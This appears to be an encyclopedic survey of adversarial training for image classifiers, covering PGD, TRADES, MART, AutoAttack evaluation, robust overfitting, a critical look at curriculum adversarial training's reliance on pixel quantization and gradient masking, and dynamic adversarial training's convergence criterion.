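# Curriculum and early-stopped (friendly) adversarial training

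## Adversarial training and the case for a strong attack

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each input so that the current model tends to misclassify it, and the model then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Most researchers regard this as the most effective practical defence against small hostile changes to images, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Curriculum adversarial training and early-stopped (or "friendly") adversarial training are variants that deliberately weaken the training attack to try to recover some of that accuracy. This conflicts with a well-supported view that the training attack should be as strong as possible.

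### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a classifier get it wrong, but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 3.5% after an attack that moved each colour value by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

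That limit of 8 is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the most the attack may change any pixel value. Papers usually write it as 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack and budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated.

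Mądry and colleagues cast adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the change to the image. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The inner maximization searches within the budget for the altered image on which the current model's loss is highest. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these highest losses over the data.

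### How the attack works

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by the same amount α in the direction that increases the loss. It then applies Π, which clips any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. PGD-K is this procedure with K steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, from a random starting point. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

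As a toy example, an image has three pixels with values 100, 200 and 50. A linear classifier gives it the score 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 8. A positive score means the classification is correct, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)). To raise the loss, the attack must lower the first and third pixels and raise the second. Starting from the clean image with α = 2 and ε = 8, PGD proceeds as follows.

| Step | Pixel values | Score | Loss |
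|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 200, 50 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 98, 202, 48 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 96, 204, 46 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 94, 206, 44 | −0.6 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 92, 208, 42 | −1.8 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 92, 208, 42 | −1.8 | 1.95 |

At step 5 the pixels would move to 90, 210 and 40, but the projection puts them back. The classifier already gets the image wrong at step 3. Step 4 doesn't change the wrong answer, but it nearly doubles the loss. In this example, the dispute over friendly adversarial training is whether the model should train on the image from step 3 or the one from step 4.

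### Why train against a strong attack

The simplest argument for a strong attack comes from the training objective. If the loss at the inner maximum is small, no change within the budget can fool the model on that image. A weak attack finds a loss below the maximum, so the training loss can be low while the loss elsewhere in the budget is high. In the toy case, a three-step attack would reach a loss of 1.04, while the worst case is 1.95.

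This argument depends on an attack that gets close to the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many altered images that were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They concluded that gradient-based attacks in general were unlikely to do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. To get a robust model, they recommended training a large network against the strongest attack available.

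A second argument concerns the outer problem. Training needs the direction in which a change of θ lowers the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max L(θ, x+δ, y), and φ is awkward to differentiate because it is itself a maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, resolves this under two conditions: the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, and a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

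In practice, this means finding the worst altered image, holding it fixed, and computing the gradient as for an ordinary training image. The theorem covers only the maximizer, so the gradient at a milder image is the gradient of a different function. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal inner solution can make the parameter update misleading.

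Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss is not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate local maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply because PGD's maxima are approximate, and cites the good results of adversarial training in practice instead. Mądry and colleagues adapt the argument by restricting it to a region of the perturbation budget in which the local maximum is the true maximum, so that the gradient there can be used to lower the worst-case loss within that region. But every altered image is the worst case in some region, even if that region contains only the image itself. The argument therefore also covers the output of a weak attack, though with a smaller region and a weaker guarantee.

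The field has also misapplied the theorem. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary that the gradient at any one maximizer yields a direction of descent. Mądry and colleagues relied on this corollary, but it can fail when several altered images tie for the highest loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two altered images tie for the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step of size η against the first gradient changes the first loss by −5η and the second by +η, so the worst-case loss rises, however small the step. A step along (0, −1) lowers both losses. The opposite direction, (0, 1), is a weighted average of the two gradients, with weights one third and two thirds. Latorre and colleagues' remedy likewise looks for the best weighted combination of the gradients at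 several adversarial examples, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training. But ordinary PGD training still performed better on networks with the usual components (ReLU units and batch normalization), and Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain why.

Even a perfect attack does not guarantee that adversarial training succeeds. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treated training as a game in which attacker and model take turns giving their best response. They proved that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the model is robust. The theory therefore gives a reason to prefer images near the maximum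 loss, but it does not prove that milder ones make training fail.

The experimental argument is stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and attacked each version on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
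| FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-7 images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network trained on FGSM images classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but it failed on every image under PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because FGSM produces a narrow set of alterations that the network learned to recognize. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) adds a geometric explanation. A one-step attack treats the loss as linear, and training on it leaves the loss sharply curved near the data. A single gradient is then a poor guide to the adversarial examples that still exist, a condition called gradient masking.

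Anyone who proposes a weaker training attack has to account for this result, but it covers only networks trained with FGSM from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to the last. FGSM uses the full budget in a single step, which differs from an attack that starts weak and grows stronger during training, or a multi-step attack that stops early on some images. Mądry and colleagues also found FGSM a reasonable training attack at smaller budgets, where the loss is close to linear.

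### The price in clean accuracy

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowered the wide model's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. A narrower network lost more, falling from 92.7% to 79.4%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training but predicted the same class for every image after PGD training. A strong attack can evidently be too much for a model with too little capacity.

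Some of the loss may be unavoidable. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which no classifier can achieve both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the flips makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push any input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%.

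The problem may be easier for photographs. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) assume that inputs of different classes lie more than twice the budget apart, and cite observations on real image data in support. Under that assumption an accurate and robust classifier exists, but they also prove that in the worst case it needs a network whose size is exponential in the input dimension. How much of the 7.9 points a better training method could recover remains an empirical question.

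Two proposals for recovering it weaken the attack. The first starts with a weak attack and strengthens it as the model improves. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT, 2018) does this by raising the number of PGD steps in stages, and dynamic adversarial training (DAT, 2019) by tightening a convergence target. The second, friendly adversarial training (FAT, 2020), stops the attack soon after it has fooled the model.

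### TRADES and MART

Two other methods change the loss but keep a full-length attack. Schemes that weaken the attack are compared against both, and FAT has versions built on each.

TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, starts from the observation that robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. The loss has a term for each:

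$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and altered images, whatever the label. The attack searches for the altered image that maximizes this difference, starting from slight random noise because the gradient of the difference is zero at the clean image. The weight 1/λ controls the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a PGD-20 attack, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A scheme that gains clean accuracy but loses robust accuracy may only be making the same tradeoff, so the claim of interest is higher clean accuracy at equal robustness.

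MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, begins from a different complaint. An "adversarial" version of an image makes little sense if the model already misclassifies the clean image, yet standard training treats both kinds of image alike. Writing p_k for the model's probability for class k, and x′ for the image that PGD returns, the loss is

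$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class and lower that of the most likely wrong class. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the output on the altered image differs from the output on the clean one. The factor 1 − p_y(x) weights this penalty most heavily when the model assigns a low probability to the correct class on the clean image. Here λ multiplies the penalty, whereas in TRADES it divides it.

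### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy in the strict sense is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images on which the model stays correct. A better attack might fool the model on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

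PGD-20, the common test in this literature, runs twenty steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The CW attack, as these papers use the name, runs PGD on a margin loss from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. (Logits are the model's raw outputs, before it turns them into probabilities.) The choice of loss matters because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero when a model is extremely confident, so PGD has no usable gradient to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the model's predictions.

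AutoAttack is the stricter standard. Croce and Hein (2020) presented it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them to a particular defence:

- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
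- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on the "difference of logits ratio". This loss divides the margin by a gap between other scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and so can succeed where gradients mislead.

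An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to 49 published deterministic models and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. At 8/255, one defence had a robust accuracy of 64.4% under APGD-CE but 37.3% under targeted APGD-DLR, so a gain on PGD-20 alone can be an artefact of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein also caution against judging an attack by its number of steps, because with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few steps. This is relevant to any curriculum that uses the number of steps as its measure of difficulty.

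RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation and exclude some kinds of model that defeat standard attacks without being more robust, such as those with random components. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model with 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which thirty restarts of Square Attack reduced to 7.4%.

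### Robust overfitting and two kinds of early stopping

Robust test accuracy also depends on when training stops. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer seldom hurts test accuracy much. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point the loss on attacked test images rises while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Robust overfitting is the resulting drop in robust test accuracy late in training, while robust training accuracy is still rising.

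One explanation, from Li and Li, is that a network can combine a classifier that is accurate on clean images with a memorized region around each training image, inside which it always gives the stored label. Such a network is robust on the training set and accurate on new clean images, but fragile on new attacked ones. Li and Li prove that it needs far fewer parameters than a robust classifier may require in the worst case.

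The simplest remedy is to use a checkpoint, a copy of the model, saved before the decline. Rice and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 model under a different kind of attack budget, a Euclidean distance of 128/255, and robust test error fell from 31.1% to 28.4%. With a well-chosen checkpoint, the original PGD training matched the robust accuracy of newer methods that had been reported to surpass it. A comparison between methods is therefore fair only if their checkpoints are chosen the same way.

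"Early stopping" refers to two different techniques in adversarial training. Training early stopping, a remedy for overfitting, ends the whole training run early or selects a checkpoint from partway through it. Attack early stopping, the central technique of friendly adversarial training, ends the PGD search for a single image before its steps run out, while training continues. A researcher can use either without the other, and a model trained with attack early stopping may still overfit if training goes on too long.

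## Raising the number of attack steps in stages

Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) starts with clean images and adds one step to the training attack whenever the model stops improving. It is named after curriculum learning, which gives a model easy tasks before hard ones. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) reported that CAT raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.18% to 69.27%. The paper's own tests show that this gain depends on a separate technique, which rounds the pixel values before they enter the model. Rounding can make a model look robust by disrupting the attack, so the gain may not reflect real robustness.

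### The case against a strong attack from the start

Cai and colleagues argued that a model trained against a strong attack from the first epoch, as Mądry and colleagues did, overfits to that attack and does worse on test data. They had evidence of two separate problems.

The robust test accuracy of a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way peaked at around 45% and then fell, a case of robust overfitting. When the same network was trained with CAT, its accuracy overtook that of the standard run at about the time of the peak and later exceeded 60%.

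A model can cope with new images and still fail against an attack that takes more steps than the one used in training. A DenseNet-161 network trained against ten-step PGD on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, reached 88% accuracy under that attack, but only 9% when the attack had 50 steps and 5% when it had 100. Some versions of CAT failed in the same way.

### The lessons

CAT uses its own form of PGD, written here as PGD(k). The attack starts at the clean image and takes k steps of size ε/k:

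$$x^{i+1} = \Omega\Big(x^i + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^i, y)\big)\Big)$$

Ω keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The k steps add up to at most ε, so the attack stays within the budget without projection. PGD(1) is the fast gradient sign method, and PGD(0) leaves the image unchanged.

Raising k lets the attack recompute the gradient more often. It does not allow larger changes, since even PGD(1) can use the whole budget. In the three-pixel example of the previous section, the classifier is linear and the gradient's signs never change, so PGD(1), PGD(4) and PGD(100) all end at the same image. The number of steps matters only where the loss is curved enough to reverse some of the signs.

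PGD(7) is also weaker than the seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues. If the gradient's sign for one pixel reverses for a single step, that pixel ends 2ε/k short of the limit and has no spare steps to make up the distance. The steps in Mądry and colleagues' attack add up to more than the limit, so a pixel can recover from a reversal.

The number of steps is also an indirect measure of difficulty because it describes the search for an altered image, not the image found. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *SAT*, expressed several curriculum schemes as limits on some property of the altered image, but they could not do this for CAT because it measures difficulty by the number of steps.

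Training proceeds in lessons, numbered from l = 0 to a maximum K. Each lesson repeats the following steps:

1. Train for one epoch on images altered by PGD(l). In lesson 0 these are simply the clean images.
2. Attack every validation image with PGD(0), PGD(1) and so on up to PGD(l), and compute the share that the model classifies correctly under all of them.
3. If this share has not risen for ten epochs, restore the parameters that gave the best share and start lesson l + 1.

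In symbols, for a validation set V, the share is

$$\tilde{l}\text{-accuracy} = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in V : f_\theta(\mathrm{PGD}(i)(x)) = y \ \text{ for all } i = 0,\dots,l\}\big|}{|V|}$$

Cai and colleagues set K to 7 on CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) and to 10 on SVHN (budget 12/255). Restoring the best parameters within each lesson is a form of early stopping of training.

The schedule reduces computation per epoch because each attack step requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. If all eight CIFAR-10 lessons lasted equally long, the average would be 3.5 steps, half as many as in standard training. But each lesson includes at least ten epochs without improvement, so the whole curriculum takes at least 80 epochs.

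*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which introduced friendly adversarial training, lists having to decide when to add attack steps as a drawback of CAT. The ten-epoch rule automates that decision during training, but someone still has to choose the waiting period and K.

### Forgetting and batch mixing

The lessons alone did not make models more robust. Cai and colleagues found that a model lost its resistance to earlier attacks as it learned to resist later ones, a problem they call catastrophic forgetting. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 classified almost all images correctly under PGD(6) and PGD(7) after lesson 7. By lesson 9, its accuracy under PGD(6) had dropped below 10%.

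This is odd if the model has learned robustness in the ordinary sense, because PGD(6) and PGD(9) search the same set of permitted changes. One possible explanation is that the network might learn to recognize the pattern that a particular k produces. PGD(k) normally moves each pixel up or down by exactly ε/k at every step, so the total change to a pixel takes one of only k + 1 evenly spaced values. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues seems to have learned FGSM's alterations in a similar way. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

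Their remedy is batch mixing. In lesson l, each training batch contains images from every attack up to PGD(l), and the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l}\alpha_i \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{PGD}(i)(x)),\,y\big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{l+1}$$

Because the weights are equal, each batch has the same number of images at each strength. With a batch size of 200, the last CIFAR-10 lesson uses 25 clean images and 25 from each of the seven attacks.

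Mixing worked against attacks the model had seen. On SVHN, it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy against all attacks up to PGD(10) from 10.72% to 79.02%. It did not improve resistance to longer attacks. Raising K cannot solve this in general, because an attacker can always take more steps than the defender trained against.

### Quantization

To defend against stronger attacks, Cai and colleagues added quantization at test time. Before classifying an image, the model rounds each pixel value to a b-bit integer. Using fewer bits gives the attacker fewer distinct images to choose from, but also removes information the classifier needs. Cai and colleagues found that four bits, or 16 levels, was the best compromise.

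They argued that rounding makes the set of possible adversarial images finite and small. A strong attack would then often produce the same rounded image as a weak one, so a model trained on the weak attack's images would already have seen it. They acknowledged that other researchers had easily broken quantization when it was the only defence, but claimed that it worked when combined with the curriculum.

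### The reported gains

Cai and colleagues measured "empirical worst-case accuracy", the share of test images on which every attack in a fixed collection fails. The collection included PGD(k) for every k from 1 to 10 and for 20, 50 and 100, black-box attacks, which do not use the model's parameters, and Carlini and Wagner's original optimization attack. The objective of this last attack penalizes changes above a threshold, and the attack lowers the threshold each time its changes stay within it. It is not the PGD variant that later papers call the CW attack.

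This rule is sound, and AutoAttack later used the same one. But the thirteen PGD attacks in the collection differ only in number of steps, and all start from the clean image. The table gives the results in percent.

| Dataset and network | Worst-case, standard adversarial training | Worst-case, CAT | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 45.39 | 65.93 | 94.31 | 88.49 |
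| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 46.18 | 69.27 | 95.70 | 90.36 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 19.59 | 75.66 | 95.66 | 95.30 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-161 | 40.38 | 74.58 | 96.65 | 95.20 |

The CIFAR-10 baselines look fair because they are close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under PGD-20. The SVHN baseline for ResNet-50 is less convincing because its training accuracy did not improve for a long time. Cai and colleagues found no obvious bug and suspected that the network was too small.

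Compared with ordinary training, CAT lowered clean accuracy by five to six points on CIFAR-10 and by about one point or less on SVHN. Cai and colleagues credit the clean images in the first lesson and in every mixed batch with limiting the loss. However, they report no clean accuracy for their own standard adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the curriculum itself recovered.

### Where the gain comes from

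Cai and colleagues also trained versions with some of the components removed. The next table combines two of their comparisons for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The first column of figures covers only the attacks up to PGD(7), without quantization, and the other two cover the full collection of attacks. All figures are percentages, and the dash marks one they did not report.

| Training | Up to PGD(7) | All attacks | All attacks, with quantization |
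|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.78 | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Curriculum | 67.48 | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Batch mixing | – | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum and mixing | 73.36 | 2.85 | 65.93 |

On CIFAR-10, the curriculum without quantization made the model less robust than standard training did. Adding batch mixing produced the highest accuracy against short attacks but almost none against the full collection of attacks. The curriculum was meant to prevent overfitting to the training attack, which Cai and colleagues had criticized in standard training, but here it caused that kind of overfitting. When they added the stronger attacks, the version with curriculum and mixing lost 70 points of accuracy, while standard training lost less than half a point.

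Quantization added 21.7 percentage points of accuracy to the curriculum and 63.1 to the curriculum with batch mixing, but only 0.9 to standard training and 1.2 to batch mixing alone. DenseNet-161 followed the same pattern, with quantization raising its accuracy under the curriculum with mixing from 1.20% to 69.27%.

To show that the order of the attacks matters, Cai and colleagues compared two quantized models. The one trained with batch mixing alone reached 39.90%, and the one that also used the curriculum reached 65.93%. The curriculum's advantage was 34 points for DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10, but only three for ResNet-50 on SVHN. Without quantization, batch mixing alone did better in all four cases. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, it reached 38.69%, and adding the curriculum reduced this to 2.85%.

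Cai and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that training on all attack strengths from the start sacrifices some resistance to weak attacks to gain resistance to strong ones. This sacrifice is unnecessary once quantization protects against strong attacks. The case for raising attack strength in stages therefore depends on whether quantization actually provides that protection.

### How far the budget reaches on a 4-bit scale

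Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the claim that rounding leaves few adversarial images. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write the rounding rule for pixel values between 0 and 1 as follows, here with 16 levels:

$$T(x) = \frac{\lfloor 15x + 0.5\rfloor}{15}$$

On the scale of 0 to 255, the levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. A change of 8 is 0.47 of the distance between levels. (Cai and colleagues use the scale 2⁴x, on which the figure is 0.50.)

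Rounding erases every change smaller than half a level only if the pixel value already sits on a level. A value of 17, for example, can move to anything from 9 to 25, all of which round back to 17. But a value of 18 can move to 26, which rounds to 34, and a value of 16 can move to 8, which rounds to 0. Of the 256 possible values, 240 can cross to a neighbouring level, and the network's input then changes by 17, more than twice the budget of 8.

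Each colour value can reach at most one of its neighbours, so it has at most two possible outcomes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If these were spread evenly over the scale, about 2,880 of them could cross to a neighbour, and the attacker could choose among 2²⁸⁸⁰ rounded images, a number with 867 digits. Although this set is finite, its size gives no reason to expect a weak and a strong attack to produce the same image.

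### Gradient masking

Rounding can also make a model look more robust than it is through gradient masking (also called gradient obfuscation). The rounding function is flat except at the thresholds, where it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels is also zero, so PGD stays at the clean image however many steps it takes.

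In *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) found that networks that use quantization internally have vanishing gradients and appear more robust than they are.

A common symptom is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. One kind of black-box attack creates adversarial images using a substitute model and tries them on the target. It should normally do worse because it has less information. If it does better, the white-box attack has probably failed for technical reasons.

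*Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports this symptom in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that rounded its internal activations to two bits after a tanh function. A variant with a different activation function showed neither masking nor a gain in robustness. Cai and colleagues give another example, thermometer encoding, a defence that also discretizes pixels. Its inventors claimed 94.77% accuracy on SVHN under white-box attacks, but its accuracy under black-box attacks was only 48.67%.

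An attacker can get around the staircase with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attack runs the real model, including the rounding, to compute its output. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the rounding with a smooth function. The simplest choice leaves the pixel unchanged. Chen and colleagues use a weighted average of the levels c_t:

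$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}$$

The larger α is, the more closely g resembles the staircase.

Cai and colleagues do not say how their white-box attacks obtained gradients through the quantizer. If the attacks had used its true derivative, PGD's steps would not have changed the input, and only the other attacks could have fooled the models. That is hard to reconcile with the quantized standard model's 46.27%, which is almost the same as without quantization.

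A more likely possibility is that they attacked the network without the quantizer and then rounded the resulting images. Such an attack would still work on a model whose weaknesses survive rounding. It could fail on a model that breaks under finely tuned changes, because rounding would destroy the tuning, even though an attack that accounted for rounding might find other changes that work. This would explain why quantization helped standard training so little and the curriculum so much. Cai and colleagues' own explanation, that the quantized model is truly robust, also fits the figures.

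Cai and colleagues include black-box attacks in their collection, which need no gradients from the target and so offer some protection against misleading results. But they do not describe the substitute models or report the black-box results separately, so a reader cannot check for the usual symptom.

### Tests with adapted attacks

Chen and colleagues tested pixel rounding with BPDA, though not on CAT. They used a 40-step attack with a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues. Rounding to 16 levels raised the model's robust accuracy from 45.50% to 47.11%, and retraining on rounded images brought it to 47.18%. These small gains resemble the one Cai and colleagues measured for standard training.

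The result for an ordinarily trained model is more informative, because CAT without its quantizer is nearly as vulnerable to attack. With a budget of only 2/255, rounding pixel values to 16 levels raised robust accuracy from 4.20% to 6.72%. Fewer than a quarter of pixel values can cross a rounding threshold at that budget, yet the attack succeeded on most images. For CAT's ResNet-50, Cai and colleagues reported that quantization raised robust accuracy from 2.85% to 65.93% at four times that budget.

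Chen and colleagues concluded that rounding is unlikely to help a fragile model except on very simple data. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so two widely separated levels are enough, and an attack can push few pixels from one level to the other. Two-level rounding raised an ordinarily trained MNIST model's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%. Photographs need many closely spaced levels to stay recognizable, and many of their pixels lie near a threshold. CAT's network was not ordinarily trained, so the comparison is indirect, but these findings still make a real gain of 63 points hard to believe.

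The only known re-examination of CAT is a footnote by Sitawarin and colleagues, who left it out of their comparison of curriculum schemes under AutoAttack. They noted that CAT had already done worse than dynamic adversarial training and that its non-differentiable component made a fair comparison difficult. They also found that it suffered from gradient obfuscation, but gave no figures. Nobody else appears to have published results for CAT under an attack adapted to its quantizer.

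The 69.27% is therefore best read as an upper bound that may be far too high. The figures without quantization avoid this problem. In those, the curriculum alone lowered robust accuracy by four to five points on both CIFAR-10 networks.

Later papers often omit this qualification. In their 2021 survey, Bai and colleagues describe CAT without mentioning quantization. They also list the 69.27% as accuracy under seven-step PGD, although Cai and colleagues measured it over the whole collection of attacks. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, still credit CAT with overcoming overfitting to attacks. They mention that models trained on weak attacks may fail against stronger ones, but not that CAT relied on quantization to deal with this.

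## Setting attack strength by a measure of convergence

Dynamic adversarial training (DAT) also strengthens the attack as training goes on. It measures attack strength by how close the attack has come to the highest loss within the budget, rather than by the number of steps. The attack on each image stops when it meets a convergence target, which tightens from epoch to epoch. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, reported that a small CIFAR-10 network trained with DAT was more accurate on clean images and more robust than one trained with standard adversarial training. A large network gained robustness but lost about two points of clean accuracy.

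### The trouble with counting steps

CAT assumes that an attack with more steps is stronger. Wang and colleagues object that extra steps can overshoot the point of highest loss and end at an image with lower loss.

This can happen even with a single pixel. Suppose the budget is 8 and the loss is 10 − (δ − 2.5)², where δ is the change to the pixel, so the loss peaks at δ = 2.5. CAT's three-step attack moves the pixel by 8/3 at a time. It goes up to 2.67, back to 0 and up to 2.67 again, where the loss is 9.97. The four-step attack moves by 2 at a time, through 2, 4 and 2, and ends at 4. CAT would treat the four-step image as the harder one, even though its loss is lower, at 7.75.

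Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that step count is a poor measure of attack strength. They trained CIFAR-10 models against PGD with between 10 and 40 steps of size ε/6, and the final robustness hardly varied. Twelve such steps can move a pixel from one edge of the perturbation budget to the other, so further steps added little. Step size mattered more, and with the number of steps fixed at 20, sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust models. They also found that CAT produced both weak and strong adversarial examples during training with a given number of steps.

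### The first-order stationary condition

Their alternative measure is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which they based on the Frank-Wolfe gap from constrained optimization. Let x⁰ be the clean image, x the altered image that the attack has reached, and g the gradient of the loss at x with respect to the pixels. Then

$$c(x) = \max_{\|z-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle z-x,\,g\rangle$$

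The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Here it gives the increase in loss from moving x to z, assuming the gradient stays the same along the way. FOSC is therefore a linear estimate of how much more the attack could raise the loss within the budget. It is never negative, because z can equal x, which gives an increase of zero.

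Computing FOSC does not require a search over z. Writing z − x as (z − x⁰) − (x − x⁰) gives

$$c(x) = \max_{\|z-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle z-x^0,\,g\rangle-\langle x-x^0,\,g\rangle$$

Only the first term depends on z. It is largest when every pixel moves by ε from its clean value in the direction of its gradient's sign, which contributes ε|gᵢ| for pixel i. These contributions add up to ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values:

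$$c(x) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x-x^0,\,g\rangle$$

With δᵢ for the change already made to pixel i, the same quantity is

$$c(x) = \sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon-\delta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$$

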